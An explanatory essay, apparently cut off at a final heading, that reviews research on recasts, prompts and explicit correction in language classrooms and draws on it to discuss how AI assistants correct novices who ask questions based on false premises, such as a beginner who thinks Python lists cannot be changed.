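# Explicit Correction and Recasts: What Language-Teaching Research Suggests for How AI Assistants Should Correct Novices

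## Recasts, prompts and explicit correction

Second-language teachers call a reply to a learner's mistake corrective feedback, and researchers in the field have argued about it for decades. Hendrickson listed the main questions in 1978: whether to correct learners at all, when, which errors, how, and who should do it. A general-purpose AI assistant such as ChatGPT faces most of these questions whenever someone bases a request on something false. Often the person asking is a novice, who knows too little about the subject to spot the mistake without help.

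Suppose a beginner learning to program in Python asks an assistant, "Python lists can't be changed once made, so how do I build a new list each time I add an item?" The premise is false, because you can add or replace items in a Python list at any time. (The beginner may be thinking of a tuple, a similar type that can't be changed.) Now suppose a learner of English tells a teacher, "Yesterday I visit my sister." The teacher understands, but the verb lacks its past-tense ending. Here are four replies that each of them could get.

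| Kind of reply | To the Python beginner | To the learner of English |
|---|---|---|
| Recast | `items = ["milk"]` and then `items.append("eggs")`, with no comment | "Oh, you visited your sister yesterday. How is she?" |
| Explicit correction | "That's not right: you can change a Python list after you make it. Use `items.append("eggs")`." | "Not *visit*, *visited*. Yesterday I visited my sister." |
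| Metalinguistic feedback | "There's a mistake in what you wrote about lists. Look up the word 'mutable'." | "You need past tense." |
| Request to try something | "Make a list, run `items[0] = "tea"`, print the list and tell me what you see." | "Could you try that sentence again?" |

A recast disturbs the beginner least. Strictly, it restates what the person said with the error corrected, without saying that there was an error. The two lines of code correct the beginner's plan in this way, though they don't restate the beginner's sentence. The code works, but someone who thinks lists are fixed can run it, see the eggs appear, and conclude that `append` builds a new list. They may then type `new_items = items.append("eggs")`, which leaves `new_items` without a list, because `append` changes the old list and returns nothing.

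Such replies are fairly common. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025), a study of programming students' exchanges with AI, found that direct runnable code was the dominant response to requests for a correction.

### Six types and two questions

The vocabulary comes from classrooms. Lyster and Ranta (1997), in *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake*, worked from recordings of French immersion classes around Montreal, where children study subjects such as science and maths in French. They sorted the teachers' replies to language errors into six types:

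- Explicit correction: the teacher gives the right form and makes clear that the pupil's version was wrong. One pupil had cut straws into different "grosseurs" (thicknesses), and the teacher asked for "longueurs" (lengths) and added "pas grosseurs".
- Recast: the teacher restates all or part of the sentence, minus the error. Putting a pupil's stray English word into French counts too.
- Clarification request: "Pardon?" or "What do you mean by that?" The trouble may lie in the grammar, or the teacher may simply not have understood.
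- Metalinguistic feedback: a comment, a piece of information or a question about whether the sentence is well formed, without the right form. A teacher who hears "le éléphant" asks whether one says "le éléphant". A bare "No" also qualifies.
- Elicitation: the teacher tries to draw the right form out of the pupil, by leaving a sentence unfinished ("Le chien peut..."), by asking how to say something in French, or by asking for the sentence again.
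- Repetition: the teacher repeats the error by itself, usually with a change of tone. "Le girafe?" (The French giraffe is feminine.)

These labels have lasted. *SLA-LENS* (2026), a system for analysing classroom transcripts, uses almost the same set.

In an early analysis, almost 15% of teachers' feedback turns mixed more than one type, and Lyster and Ranta assigned each of these to a single type. If a teacher repeated the error and added a clue or a question, the turn was classified by the clue or question. If a teacher supplied the right form and also marked the error, the turn counted as explicit correction. So "No. Try again. Me-te-o-ro-lo-gist. Say it." was explicit correction, even though it ends by asking the pupil to speak. Such rules are also useful for classifying assistants' answers, which are longer and can include a hint, a fix and a comment.

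Two questions separate the six types. Does the reply flag the error? Does it contain the right version? Ellis (2009), in *Corrective Feedback and Teacher Development*, combined them into a grid, which looks like this with Lyster and Ranta's types in it:

| | Contains the right version | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Does not flag the error | Recast | Repetition, clarification request |
| Flags the error | Explicit correction | Metalinguistic feedback, elicitation |

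In this literature, "explicit" feedback lets the learner know there was an error, but it doesn't necessarily give the answer. *Implicit and Explicit Corrective Feedback and the Acquisition of L2 Grammar* (Ellis, Loewen and Erlam, 2006) compared implicit feedback with explicit feedback in the form of metalinguistic explanation. Its example of metalinguistic feedback, "You need past tense", leaves the learner to come up with the verb. If explicit feedback works better in a study like this, that isn't an argument for giving learners the answer.

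The right-hand column of the grid holds the prompts. In *Oral Feedback in Classroom SLA* (SLA is second-language acquisition), Lyster and Saito (2010) use "prompts" for all four types of feedback that withhold the right form and give the learner clues to it. They think it is more useful to classify feedback by whether it supplies the right form than by whether it is implicit or explicit, partly because a teacher can decide on the spot whether to give the answer. But how explicit the reply seems to the learner depends on many other factors.

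Ellis calls his own grid "somewhat crude" because a recast can be long or short, can carry heavy stress on the corrected word, and can follow a pointed repetition of the error. He quotes an exchange from an experiment by Doughty and Varela in which a learner says "I think that the worm will go under the soil." The teacher repeats the sentence as a question, waits, gets no answer, and then says "I thought that the worm would go under the soil." This correction is hard to miss, but it is still a recast.

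The request to try something is also hard to classify. In the language lesson it is an elicitation, which Ellis classes as explicit, presumably because the teacher's pause tends to fall just where the error was. On a screen, "run this and tell me what you see" doesn't point to an error, so the Python version belongs with the implicit strategies.

Prompts have a more serious limit, especially for novices, because learners can correct themselves only if they already have the knowledge, as Ellis points out. He borrows Corder's 1967 distinction between mistakes, which are slips by someone who knows better, and errors, which come from a gap in knowledge. "Pardon?" can fix a slip, but it can't teach a past tense the learner has never met, and "Are you sure?" won't teach a beginner how Python lists behave. Long, the best-known advocate of recasts, similarly objected that learners mainly need to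 acquire new knowledge, while prompts only exercise what they already know. Lyster answered that new knowledge also needs practice before it sticks. The Python request partly avoids the problem because the computer prints the answer, so the beginner doesn't have to know it.

### Positive and negative evidence

Researchers also sort replies by the information they contain. Positive evidence shows the learner what is right, and negative evidence indicates, directly or indirectly, that something is wrong.

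An explicit correction carries both positive and negative evidence. Ellis and colleagues give the example "No, not goed—went", in which the first half rejects the wrong form and the second half gives the right one. A prompt carries only negative evidence. A recast always carries positive evidence, because it contains the right form. Lyster and Saito, following earlier work by Ellis and Sheen, hold that a recast carries negative evidence only if the learner perceives that the teacher meant to correct, so some pupils may take it as ordinary conversation.

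Some theorists think that positive evidence is enough. Krashen, the usual example, called error correction "a serious mistake". But his argument was about how people absorb the grammar of a language, and it applies poorly to the Python beginner. Working examples of `append` are positive evidence, but they all fit the belief that `append` silently builds a new list, so the beginner could read fifty of them and keep that belief. Something has to contradict it, and the explicit correction does that in a sentence. The small experiment with `items[0]` does it too, with evidence from the computer, because the first item is now tea, which couldn't happen if lists were fixed.

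### Uptake, repair and noticing

Uptake is the learner's immediate reaction to a correction, whether or not it fixes the error. Lyster and Ranta, who took the term from the philosophy of language, counted a pupil's next utterance as uptake if it responded in some way to the teacher's attempt to draw attention to what the pupil had said. If the pupil, a classmate or the teacher carried on with the topic instead, there was no uptake.

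Repair is uptake that corrects the error. A pupil might repeat the teacher's version, work it into a longer sentence, or find the right form alone after a prompt. Lyster and Ranta also counted it as repair when a classmate supplied the form. Other uptake left the error in place, as when pupils repeated it, made a new one, hesitated, fixed only part of it or answered a different point. Some said "yes", which the researchers read as agreement that the teacher had said what the pupil meant. A user who answers the two lines of code with "Perfect, thanks!" is responding in much the same way.

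Noticing is a person's awareness that a reply was a correction, and of what it corrected. It can't be observed directly, and neither uptake nor repair is a dependable sign of it. Ellis and colleagues think it reasonable to treat repair as a measure of noticing, but they add that a learner can notice a correction and show no uptake. A learner can also produce a repair without noticing the correction. One of the Montreal pupils used the wrong phrase for doing something with his or her foot, heard the teacher say "avec mon pied", and repeated it. This counts as repair, but it may also be an echo, and Lyster and Ranta warn that a pupil who repeats the teacher's words hasn't necessarily understood them as a correction. Similarly, the Python beginner who pastes in the `append` line has correct code but perhaps the same idea about lists as before.

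### Why a polite correction can go unseen

There is a good case for recasts. Long argues that a recast gives learners the right form when they have something to say, so they meet form and meaning together, and that it doesn't interrupt them. Krashen worried that open correction puts students on the defensive and teaches them to avoid difficult sentences, but a recast is unlikely to do either. *AI Twin* (2026), which describes an AI speaking partner for learners of English, also reports in its review of the research that recasts keep a conversation flowing and can reduce anxiety.

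But learners may not see a recast as a correction. *AI Twin* also makes this point, and adds that some learners take the restated sentence for confirmation, because teachers also repeat correct sentences to encourage the pupil or build on the point. French-speaking teachers even call recasts "échos". Sometimes teachers add praise. When a Montreal pupil left a small word out of the French for maple sap, the teacher supplied the full phrase and then said "C'est bien." Designers of AI tutors have copied the habit. *Practicing a Second Language Without Fear* (2025), which builds mixed-reality characters for group conversation, includes a model recast in the characters' instructions. The learner says "He go to school" and the character replies, "Yes, he goes to school every day," so the correction begins by agreeing with the learner.

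According to Carroll, a linguist whose theory Ellis and colleagues summarise, feedback works only if learners recognise it as corrective and can locate the error. The code with `append` does badly on both counts, since it looks like a plain answer to the question and has no visible link to the words "can't be changed". A recast is polite and keeps the conversation moving, but it may do little good if the beginner never sees it as a correction. In the classrooms Lyster and Ranta studied, teachers used recasts more than any other kind of feedback, but recasts were the least likely to draw a reaction from learners.

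### Who has compared language teaching with AI assistants

A few researchers have connected AI correction with research on recasts and explicit correction, nearly always for language learners. Šekrst and Kovačić (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*. They pasted twenty flawed sentences of the kind their biotechnology students write into ChatGPT, with no further instructions. ChatGPT returned corrected versions without explaining the errors, and the researchers likened these corrections to Lyster and Ranta's recasts. When they told models to identify and explain each error, the models did so, with mixed success on technical vocabulary. *Concept Tokens* (2026) tests ways of steering a language model that plays an English teacher, and sorts its replies into recasts, explicit corrections and no correction. Kim (2024), in *Effects of learner uptake following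 automatic corrective recast from Artificial Intelligence chatbots*, studies how learners respond to chatbot recasts.

None of these studies deals with people who are wrong about Python, medicine or tax, so applying the classroom findings to them is an inference. It calls for care because Lyster and Ranta left errors of fact out of their count. When a pupil dated the first chocolate-covered marshmallow biscuit to 1967 and the teacher said that was wrong, they recorded no error because the pupil's French was correct. A beginner who is wrong about Python but writes correct English is making the same kind of mistake.

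Research on how assistants respond to false statements has developed largely separately from research on language teaching. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how language models respond when users state something untrue, and uses its own labels to separate explicit refutation from indirect pushback, such as hedging or offering an alternative. The researchers also wanted to label replies that contradicted the user through their technical content alone, with no phrase to signal disagreement. These replies are about as close as a factual answer gets to a recast. The researchers left them out because annotators couldn't label them reliably, even though the annotators had the full replies and were looking for disagreement.

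## How often learners notice and act on a correction

Pupils in the Montreal immersion classes reacted to fewer than a third of recasts and corrected the error after fewer than a fifth. Lyster and Ranta counted these reactions in 27 lessons, totalling 18.3 hours, from four classes in Grades 4 and 5. About half the lessons were in science, social studies or maths, and the rest were themed French lessons. The researchers left out grammar lessons because they wanted to see how teachers handle errors when the class is focused on something else. The teachers knew the study was about classroom talk but not that it was about correction.

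About a third of the pupils' turns contained an error or a lapse into English. The teachers responded to 62% of these turns, and 375 of their 686 replies (55%) were recasts. The table shows what the pupils did next.

| Teacher's reply | Number | Pupil repaired the error | Pupil reacted but didn't repair it | No uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | 375 | 18% | 13% | 69% |
| Elicitation | 94 | 46% | 54% | 0% |
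| Clarification request | 73 | 27% | 60% | 12% |
| Metalinguistic feedback | 58 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Explicit correction | 50 | 36% | 14% | 50% |
| Repetition | 36 | 31% | 47% | 22% |

Explicit correction led to repair twice as often as recasts did, but there were only 50 explicit corrections, and pupils didn't react to half of them. Prompts led to uptake even more often, partly because a teacher who says "Le chien peut..." and stops is waiting for an answer, which makes some reaction almost certain, while a teacher who recasts isn't waiting for one. In 75% of the cases without uptake, the teacher had moved on before any pupil could respond.

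That 75% covers all kinds of feedback. If it also holds for recasts alone, the teachers carried straight on after about 195 of the 375 recasts, and pupils reacted to 115 of the other 180, or nearly two-thirds. This is only a rough estimate, but it means that the 69% can't be read as the share of recasts that pupils missed.

The 18% repair rate for recasts measures how often pupils repeated the teacher's correction, while the 46% for elicitations measures how often they or a classmate came up with the right form. A recast already contains that form, so the pupil can only repeat it, alone or inside a longer sentence. All 66 repairs after recasts were repetitions of this kind, and so were all 18 after explicit corrections. In the other 100 repairs, which followed prompts, the pupil or a classmate came up with the form. This split follows from the definitions and would be the same in any classroom.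 Lyster and Ranta think that coming up with the form may matter for learning, because pupils practise recalling what they half know and have to rethink their guesses about French. But they recorded only the next turn, and they call any claim about learning speculative.

One of the four teachers had a more advanced class, whose pupils had done nearly all their schooling in French since Grade 1. Recasts made up 39% of her feedback, compared with 60% to 68% for the other three teachers. Her pupils reacted to 70% of her corrections, compared with 43% to 50% in the other classes. The researchers suggest that she could push her pupils because they knew more.

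### Adults who are nearly beginners

Panova and Lyster (2002), in *Patterns of Corrective Feedback and Uptake in an Adult ESL Classroom*, expected adults to react to recasts more often than children, because adults set out to learn more deliberately. They analysed 10 of the 18 hours they recorded in a Montreal class in English as a second language (ESL). The 25 students were aged 17 to 55, most were from Haiti, and the teacher considered them beginners. Recasts again made up 55% of the teacher's 412 corrections. Another 22% were translations, in which the teacher put a student's French into English.

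The adult students reacted to 40% of the recasts and repaired the error after 13%. The Montreal school study, in which children reacted to 31% of recasts, counted translations as recasts. If translations are counted here too, the adults reacted to 34% and repaired the error after 10%, so they did no better than the children. The teacher corrected explicitly only nine times, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. The students reacted to three of those corrections and never repaired the error.

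The 226 recasts led to 29 repairs, and one student produced 53% of them, or about 15. He spoke more than most of the class, probably because his English was better. At the end of the first lesson the researchers observed, he asked the teacher why she didn't correct his errors, and she answered that she had to attend to the other students too. He may have wanted more correction than he was getting, or he may not have recognised some of it as correction. Panova and Lyster take his share of the repairs as a sign that stronger learners are more likely to notice that a recast corrects them, and they cite three other studies that point the same way. If they are right, recasts may work less well for novices.

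### Why pupils of Japanese repeated the recasts

Uptake after recasts isn't always low. *Interactional Feedback and Instructional Counterbalance* (Lyster and Mori, 2006) compares the Montreal recordings with 14.8 hours of recordings from three Japanese immersion classes at an American elementary school. The two Japanese teachers also relied on recasts (65% of their feedback), but their pupils responded to them more often.

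| Teacher's reply | French: any reaction | French: repair | Japanese: any reaction | Japanese: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | 32% | 19% | 72% | 50% |
| Prompt | 88% | 38% | 89% | 42% |
| Explicit correction | 50% | 35% | 75% | 50% |

In the Japanese classes, 68% of repairs followed recasts, while in the French classes 53% followed prompts. The researchers describe this as a reversal, but those shares depend heavily on how often the teachers used each kind of feedback. The rates in the table show a narrower difference. Prompts worked about equally well in both settings, while recasts worked far less well than prompts in the French classes and slightly better than prompts in the Japanese classes.

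The Japanese classes spent more time practising speech for its own sake, by repeating or reading aloud. This took up 22% of their time, against 5% in the French classes. The Japanese classes also spent 17% of their time repeating things in chorus after the teacher, which the French classes never did. Children who are used to repeating after the teacher will probably repeat a recast too. When one pupil got a Japanese verb wrong, the teacher gave the right form and the pupil repeated it at once. In a French class in Montreal, a pupil used the wrong auxiliary verb when explaining that his grandmother had never been to the Biodome. The teacher recast the sentence, but the pupil made much the same mistake when describing his next outing. The teacher then asked him what Jungle Adventure was.

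Lyster and Mori also guess that the pupils learning Japanese may have paid more attention to form because Japanese has little in common with English in its grammar or writing, and because they hardly met it outside school, whereas French is all around a child in Montreal. From these results they propose the counterbalance hypothesis, which holds that feedback does most good when it draws learners' attention to whatever the class otherwise neglects. On this view, children absorbed in a science topic need a prompt to make them think about grammar, while those who practise accuracy all the time will notice the correction in a recast, which also keeps them thinking about what they mean.

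This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. In the same observations, the French classes spent far more time on language as a topic than the Japanese classes did (32% against 7%), so the main evidence that the Japanese classes were more concerned with form is the chorus work and the guesses. The high repair rate is also harder to interpret because chorus work may have taught the children to listen for corrections, or just to repeat whatever the teacher said.

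Other comparisons suggest that the setting matters. Sheen (2004) found that learners in New Zealand and Korea took up recasts more often than learners in the two Canadian settings. Oliver and Mackey (2003) found that young learners of English changed their sentence after 85% of recasts when the class was discussing language itself, and after none when the teacher was organising the class. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a Python program is usually trying to get the program working, so their setting is closer to the science lesson than to the chorus.

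### How a recast gets lost among other repetitions

Teachers also repeat correct sentences, so pupils can't always tell a recast from a plain repetition. In *Recasts, Repetition, and Ambiguity in L2 Classroom Discourse*, Lyster (1998) sorted the 377 recasts in the Montreal lessons by their function in the conversation and compared them with the teachers' repetitions of correct sentences.

Lyster (1997), an earlier talk in *The classroom and immersion pedagogy*, reports that teachers recast 11% of pupils' turns and repeated a correct sentence after 19%. A child whose sentence was said back could therefore assume it had been right, and more often than not it had been. The form of the reply was little help in telling recasts from repetitions. About 85% of both were statements and the rest were questions, and 77% to 79% of both added no new information.

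Praise made corrections even harder to notice. The teachers said "yes", "très bien" or something similar with about a quarter each of their recasts, their repetitions of correct sentences, and the errors they let pass uncorrected. They were approving of what the child had said about marmots or chocolate, so the praise didn't indicate whether the French was correct.

Yet the pupils seem to have sensed a difference between recasts and repetitions of correct sentences, reacting to 31% of the recasts but only 5% of the repetitions. Lyster suspects that teachers wait a little longer after a recast, or look at the pupil in a way that invites a reply, which audio recordings can't show. If he is right, pupils recognize a recast as a correction partly from cues other than the words.

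### Asking learners what they noticed

A learner's reaction to a correction is only indirect evidence of noticing, so several researchers have asked learners what they noticed. Mackey, Gass and McDonough (2000), in *How Do Learners Perceive Interactional Feedback?*, had 17 adults each work with an interviewer to find the differences between two pictures by talking about them. The interviewer responded naturally to errors, sometimes with a recast and sometimes by asking what the learner meant. Immediately afterwards, a second researcher played back the video, paused it after each of these responses and asked the learner what they had been thinking at the time.

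The ten learners of English correctly identified the subject of 83% of the vocabulary corrections (10 of 12), 60% of the pronunciation corrections and only 13% of the grammar corrections. They thought 38% of the grammar corrections were about getting their meaning across. When one learner said "It have mixed colors", the interviewer replied "It has mixed colors." Asked what they had been thinking, the learner said, "Nothing, she just repeat what I said." The seven learners of Italian recognised 24% of the grammar corrections as being about grammar.

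These figures call for caution. The interviewers mixed recasts with other kinds of feedback, so the figures don't measure recasts alone, and the learners of English had to describe their thoughts in English, where a remark about verb agreement may be hard to make. But smaller studies also found that learners miss many corrections. In a 1995 study, Roberts showed three learners of Japanese a video of their own class and asked them to note each correction. Published summaries differ on the best learner's score, but all three spotted fewer than half. Slimani asked young adults to list what they had noticed in their English lessons. They left out 36% of the points the teachers had dealt with, and most of the omitted points were recasts.

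Philp's 2003 study found a much better result. Native speakers talked with 33 adult learners and recast every faulty question the learners asked. When a sound played, the learners had to repeat the recast they had just heard, and they repeated more than 70% of the recasts correctly. But this tests whether learners registered the words, and they can repeat a sentence accurately without knowing that the speaker meant it as a correction. A test with a signal also makes people more alert.

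Carpenter, Jeon and colleagues (2006), in *Learners' Interpretations of Recasts*, tested whether learners recognize recasts as corrections. They showed 34 advanced learners of English short video clips, each played three times, of a native speaker replying to another learner. The viewers had to say whether the speaker was correcting an error, repeating in order to understand, giving instructions or doing something else, or answer that they didn't know. Half of them heard the learner's sentence ("Huge wave crashed") and then the reply ("A huge wave crashed"), and they identified 33% of the recasts. The other half heard only the reply and identified 20%, about what guessing among the five answers would give. Both groups were most likely to take a recast for a plain repetition.

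Even the better score is poor for advanced learners who knew they were looking for corrections. They were judging other people's errors, though, and learners may be quicker to hear a change to their own sentences. Burrill's review *How Useful are Recasts?* describes more encouraging results from a 2007 study by Kim and Han. Learners in four English classes in Korea watched recordings of their own lessons and recognised 69% of the simple recasts that the teacher had meant as corrections, and 58% of the complex ones. Korea is also one of the places where Sheen found high uptake, so these learners may have been more used to listening for form.

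### What makes a recast easier to spot

Short recasts are easier to notice. In Philp's study, learners recalled a recast less accurately when it was longer and when it changed more of their sentence. Roberts's learners were more likely to identify a recast as a correction if the teacher had cut it down to the faulty part, though they still missed more than half of these. In the immersion classes Chaudron observed in the 1970s, pupils corrected their errors more often when the teacher shortened the sentence and stressed the corrected word, and seldom did so when the teacher expanded it. Sheen also observed stress and rising intonation in the New Zealand and Korean recasts.

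The gap between the two groups of video viewers suggests that a clear contrast with the error also helps. The teacher in Doughty and Varela's study always repeated the error before she recast it. Lyster and Mori report that by the start of the second of three sessions, her pupils were correcting themselves before she could recast. The repetition contributed to that result at least as much as the recast did, since the pupils were responding to the repeated error.

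The kind of error also matters. Lyster analyzed 921 errors from the Montreal lessons in *Negotiation of Form, Recasts, and Explicit Correction in Relation to Error Types* and found that recasts worked well for pronunciation, while prompts led to more repair of vocabulary and grammar. But the teachers mostly used recasts for grammar, where learners are least likely to notice them.

So learners are most likely to notice a recast that is short, contains no praise, changes and stresses only one thing, and follows the error closely enough for them to compare the two. None of these features is enough on its own. The Montreal pupils reacted to fewer than a third of the recasts, even though nearly four in five came without any added information.

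### What silence after a recast means

Long argues that low uptake doesn't count against recasts. In Carpenter and colleagues' summary, he says that doubts about recasts rest on what learners do in the next turn, which isn't the same as learning, and that a recast may take effect later. Other researchers support him. Oliver observed in 1995 that learners often have no opportunity to respond. Mackey and Philp found in 1998 that learners could benefit from recasts whether or not they responded, and suggested that uptake might be a red herring.

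The Montreal figures support part of this, since it was usually the teacher who moved on. The silence after explicit corrections supports it too. Pupils did not react to half of these corrections, but many of the silent pupils must have noticed them, because "You should say..." is hard to mistake for agreement.

Learners who repeat a correction may be more likely to learn from it, but uptake is only weak evidence of whether they did. Lyster and Mori cite three studies that link repeating a recast to noticing or learning. In one, learners who repeated a recast were more likely to have understood that it was a correction. Havranek and Cesnik found in 2001 that the recasts learners didn't repeat were the least effective feedback on later tests, and Loewen found in 2005 that repeating a recast was the best indicator of later learning. But stronger learners may both repeat more and learn more,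 as the talkative man in the adult class perhaps did. Burrill also describes a 2006 study by Loewen and Philp in which elicitations led to successful uptake far more often than recasts (83% against 60%), yet scores on later tests didn't differ significantly.

Learners often don't notice that a recast is a correction, but Leeman's 2003 experiment on Spanish adjective endings suggests how recasts could still teach them. Leeman separated the components of a recast and gave them to different groups. Only the group that heard recasts and the group that heard correct forms made more prominent, with no sign that anything had been wrong, improved significantly. Recasts may therefore work mainly as positive evidence (clear examples of correct forms) given at a good moment.

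It is reasonable to defend recasts in grammar teaching as clear examples, but anyone who does so gives up the claim that recasts tell learners they were wrong. A learner of Spanish might pick up an adjective ending from a clear example without realising they had been getting it wrong, but a Python beginner can keep a false belief after seeing any number of clear examples.

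## Which kind of correction teaches most

A learner's immediate response to a correction doesn't reliably show whether they learned from it, so researchers test learners later. In the usual experiment, they test everyone, correct one group with recasts and another group in some other way, then test everyone again soon afterwards and once more after a few weeks. The delayed posttest matters most because learners can often repeat a corrected form the next day but forget it within a month.

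Ellis and colleagues ran an experiment like this with 34 learners in three classes at a private language school in New Zealand. The learners were 25 years old on average, and most came from East Asia. They had studied English for about seven years, but the school placed them at lower-intermediate level. The corrections focused on the regular past tense, as in "visited". One class of 12 got recasts, another class of 12 got metalinguistic feedback, and a control class of ten continued its normal lessons.

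The two corrected classes did an hour of speaking tasks over two days. On the first day, groups of three read a short story, gave it back, and retold it from pictures and a list of verbs. On the second, they described a character's day off while the others put picture cards in order. One of the researchers taught both classes. When a learner in the recast class said "they follow follow follow him", the researcher said "Followed." When a learner in the metalinguistic class said "He kiss her", the researcher said "Kiss—you need past tense", and the learner said "He kissed." The recast class got 52 corrections and the metalinguistic class 40, only three or four per learner, though the rest of the class could hear them too.

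The main test was oral imitation. Learners heard statements such as "An American invent Microsoft Word", indicated whether they agreed, and then repeated them in correct English. They had to think about the meaning and answer straight away, so the test is meant to measure what they can do without stopping to apply a rule. The table gives the share of past-tense items they got right.

| Class | Before the tasks | The day after | 12 days later |
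|---|---|---|---|
| Metalinguistic feedback | 39% | 50% | 69% |
| Recasts | 24% | 36% | 44% |
| Control | 25% | 32% | 33% |

After the researchers adjusted for the metalinguistic class's higher starting scores, the classes didn't differ significantly on the day after the tasks. Twelve days later, the metalinguistic class scored significantly higher than both the others, while the recast class's lead over the control group wasn't significant. Ellis and colleagues think the comment made learners more aware of the gap between what they had said and the correct form, and that this awareness helped them absorb the ending later. These learners had three to five hours of English lessons a day, so they had plenty of chances to hear it.

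The metalinguistic class also did better on verbs that hadn't come up in the tasks, gaining 31 percentage points while the recast class gained 12. On the verbs that had come up, the metalinguistic class gained 30 points and the recast class 33. The recasts seem to have taught learners particular verbs, while the comment about the past tense reminded them of a rule that they could use with any regular verb.

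The learners already knew that rule. On a written test before the tasks, they judged 75% of past-tense sentences correctly, and when they saw a past-tense error underlined, nearly all of them could correct and explain it. The researchers chose the past tense to find out whether correction helps people use a rule they know but forget when they speak.

There are other reasons for caution. The experiment had only one class for each kind of feedback, so any other difference between the classes could have affected the results. The control class gained 21 points on the verbs from the tasks without doing the tasks, so something other than the tasks could raise scores. Nobody in the experiment got explicit correction.

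### Rules, examples and new cases

Other experiments suggest that learners find a rule easier to apply to new cases than an example. Carroll and Swain (1993) studied 100 Spanish-speaking adults learning English verbs that allow two word orders, as in "give the book to Ann" and "give Ann the book". According to the summary by Ellis and colleagues, one group got an explanation of the rule, one was told only that the sentence was wrong, one got recasts, one got a hint about the rule, and a fifth got no correction. All four corrected groups later did better than the fifth at producing sentences without help, and the group that got the explanation did best.

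Carroll used the same five conditions in a 2001 study of nouns formed from verbs, such as "helping" from "help". Every kind of correction helped learners with the words they had practised, but only the groups given the rule or a hint about it could handle new words. The recast group couldn't, much like the recast class in New Zealand.

Two studies found no clear advantage for explaining the rule. In 2001, Kim and Mathes repeated Carroll and Swain's comparison of rules and recasts with 20 Korean adults and found no significant difference, although a group that small would reveal only a large difference. The learners said they preferred the explicit feedback. Sanz (2003) had 28 university students practise Spanish pronouns on a computer. After an error, some saw an explanation of the rule and the others saw only "Sorry, try again." Both groups improved by about the same amount, perhaps because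 the exercises already directed their attention to the grammar.

Lyster (2004) gave 10- and 11-year-olds in French immersion lessons on whether nouns are masculine or feminine. During the lessons, one group got recasts, one got prompts and one got no correction. A control group didn't have the lessons. The children took four tests soon afterwards and again eight weeks later, which gives eight results. The group with prompts beat the control group on all eight, the group with recasts on five, and the group with lessons alone on four, so recasts added little to the lessons. But the difference between prompts and recasts was smaller than these counts suggest, because recasts worked as well as prompts when the children spoke and less well only when they wrote, according to Lyster and Ranta (2013) in *The Case for Variety in Corrective Feedback Research*.

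The same article describes an experiment by Yang and Lyster (2010) with 72 university students in China. Recasts and prompts worked equally well for irregular past tenses, such as "went", but prompts worked better for regular ones. This fits the results from New Zealand. Learners have to memorise "went" by itself, so a recast gives them everything they need, but the regular ending is a rule they have to apply to other verbs.

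Havranek and Cesnik (2003) studied conditions closest to ordinary teaching. They collected about 1,700 corrections from normal lessons for university students of English, then tested the students on the corrected points. Students did best after they had corrected themselves in response to a prompt, less well after an explicit correction, and worst after a recast alone. Few other studies rank all three. But students who can correct themselves probably know the form already, which makes prompts look more effective than they are.

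### Effect sizes

Experiments use different tests, so reviewers convert their results to a common scale before combining them. They call the converted figure an effect size. The usual one, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *SD*

*M*₁ is the corrected group's average score, *M*₂ is the comparison group's, and *SD* combines the spread of the two groups. Twelve days after the tasks, the metalinguistic class in New Zealand averaged 69% and the control class 33%, with a standard deviation of about 18 points, so *d* is 36/18, or 2.0. For the recast class, *d* is about 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means that the average corrected learner did better than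 about 69% of the control group.

This kind of effect size doesn't adjust for where the groups started. The metalinguistic class was already about 0.9 standard deviations ahead of the control class before the tasks, so correction can't account for the whole 2.0.

Lyster and Saito combined the results of 15 published classroom experiments, with 827 learners in total, in a meta-analysis. They compared corrected groups with control groups on tests after the lessons and, where they could, compared each group's scores before and after the lessons. The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how uncertain each average is.

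| Feedback | Compared with control groups | Compared with the group's own earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Recasts | 0.53 (0.32 to 0.74) | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.86) |
| Prompts | 0.83 (0.56 to 1.10) | 1.14 (0.89 to 1.39) |
| Explicit correction | 0.84 (0.57 to 1.11) | 0.60 (0.23 to 0.97) |
| None | | 0.39 (0.30 to 0.48) |

All three kinds of correction worked. Recasts seem well behind in the first column of results, but the intervals overlap. The true effect could be as high as 0.74 for recasts, and as low as 0.56 for prompts and 0.57 for explicit correction. Lyster and Saito treat a difference as significant only if the intervals don't overlap, and only one comparison between kinds of correction meets that standard. In the last column, the interval for recasts ends at 0.86 and the one for prompts starts at 0.89. This test is strict, since two averages can differ significantly even if their intervals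 overlap a little. But most experiments contributed several effect sizes, which makes the intervals narrower than they should be.

Explicit correction is level with prompts in one column and last in the other. The column where it comes last is weaker evidence because it rests on only three studies, but the 0.84 has problems too. Only one of the six studies behind it, Sheen (2007), compared explicit correction directly with recasts. Comparing 0.84 with 0.53 therefore mostly means comparing different learners who took different tests on different points of grammar.

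The six studies also delivered explicit correction in very different ways:

- In Sheen's study, adults retold stories, and the teacher gave the right form with a reason. One example was "The fox", followed by an explanation that the speaker had already mentioned a fox and so needed "the".
- In DeKeyser's (1993), a teacher of French corrected errors often and openly, but the one example in the paper is "How many times?", which is closer to a prompt.
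- In the other four, the teacher led students into making an error, wrote it on the board and crossed it out. Then the teacher wrote the right form, said it aloud and briefly explained it.

In most of these studies, then, explicit correction included a reason as well as the right answer, so the 0.84 doesn't measure the effect of "No, *visited*" alone.

Lyster and Saito also count the metalinguistic feedback in the New Zealand study as a prompt, so one of the best-known results in favour of explicit feedback raises their estimated effect of prompts.

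Younger learners gained more from correction than older ones. They also got more of it, as the two experiments with children lasted 7.5 and 9 hours, while two of those with adults lasted 90 minutes. Lyster and Saito think age is the more likely explanation. In a further analysis, which they considered too small to report in full, prompts seemed to work better than recasts mainly for younger learners, and the two might work about equally well for older ones. The averages may therefore not hold for adults.

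### Why the reviews disagree

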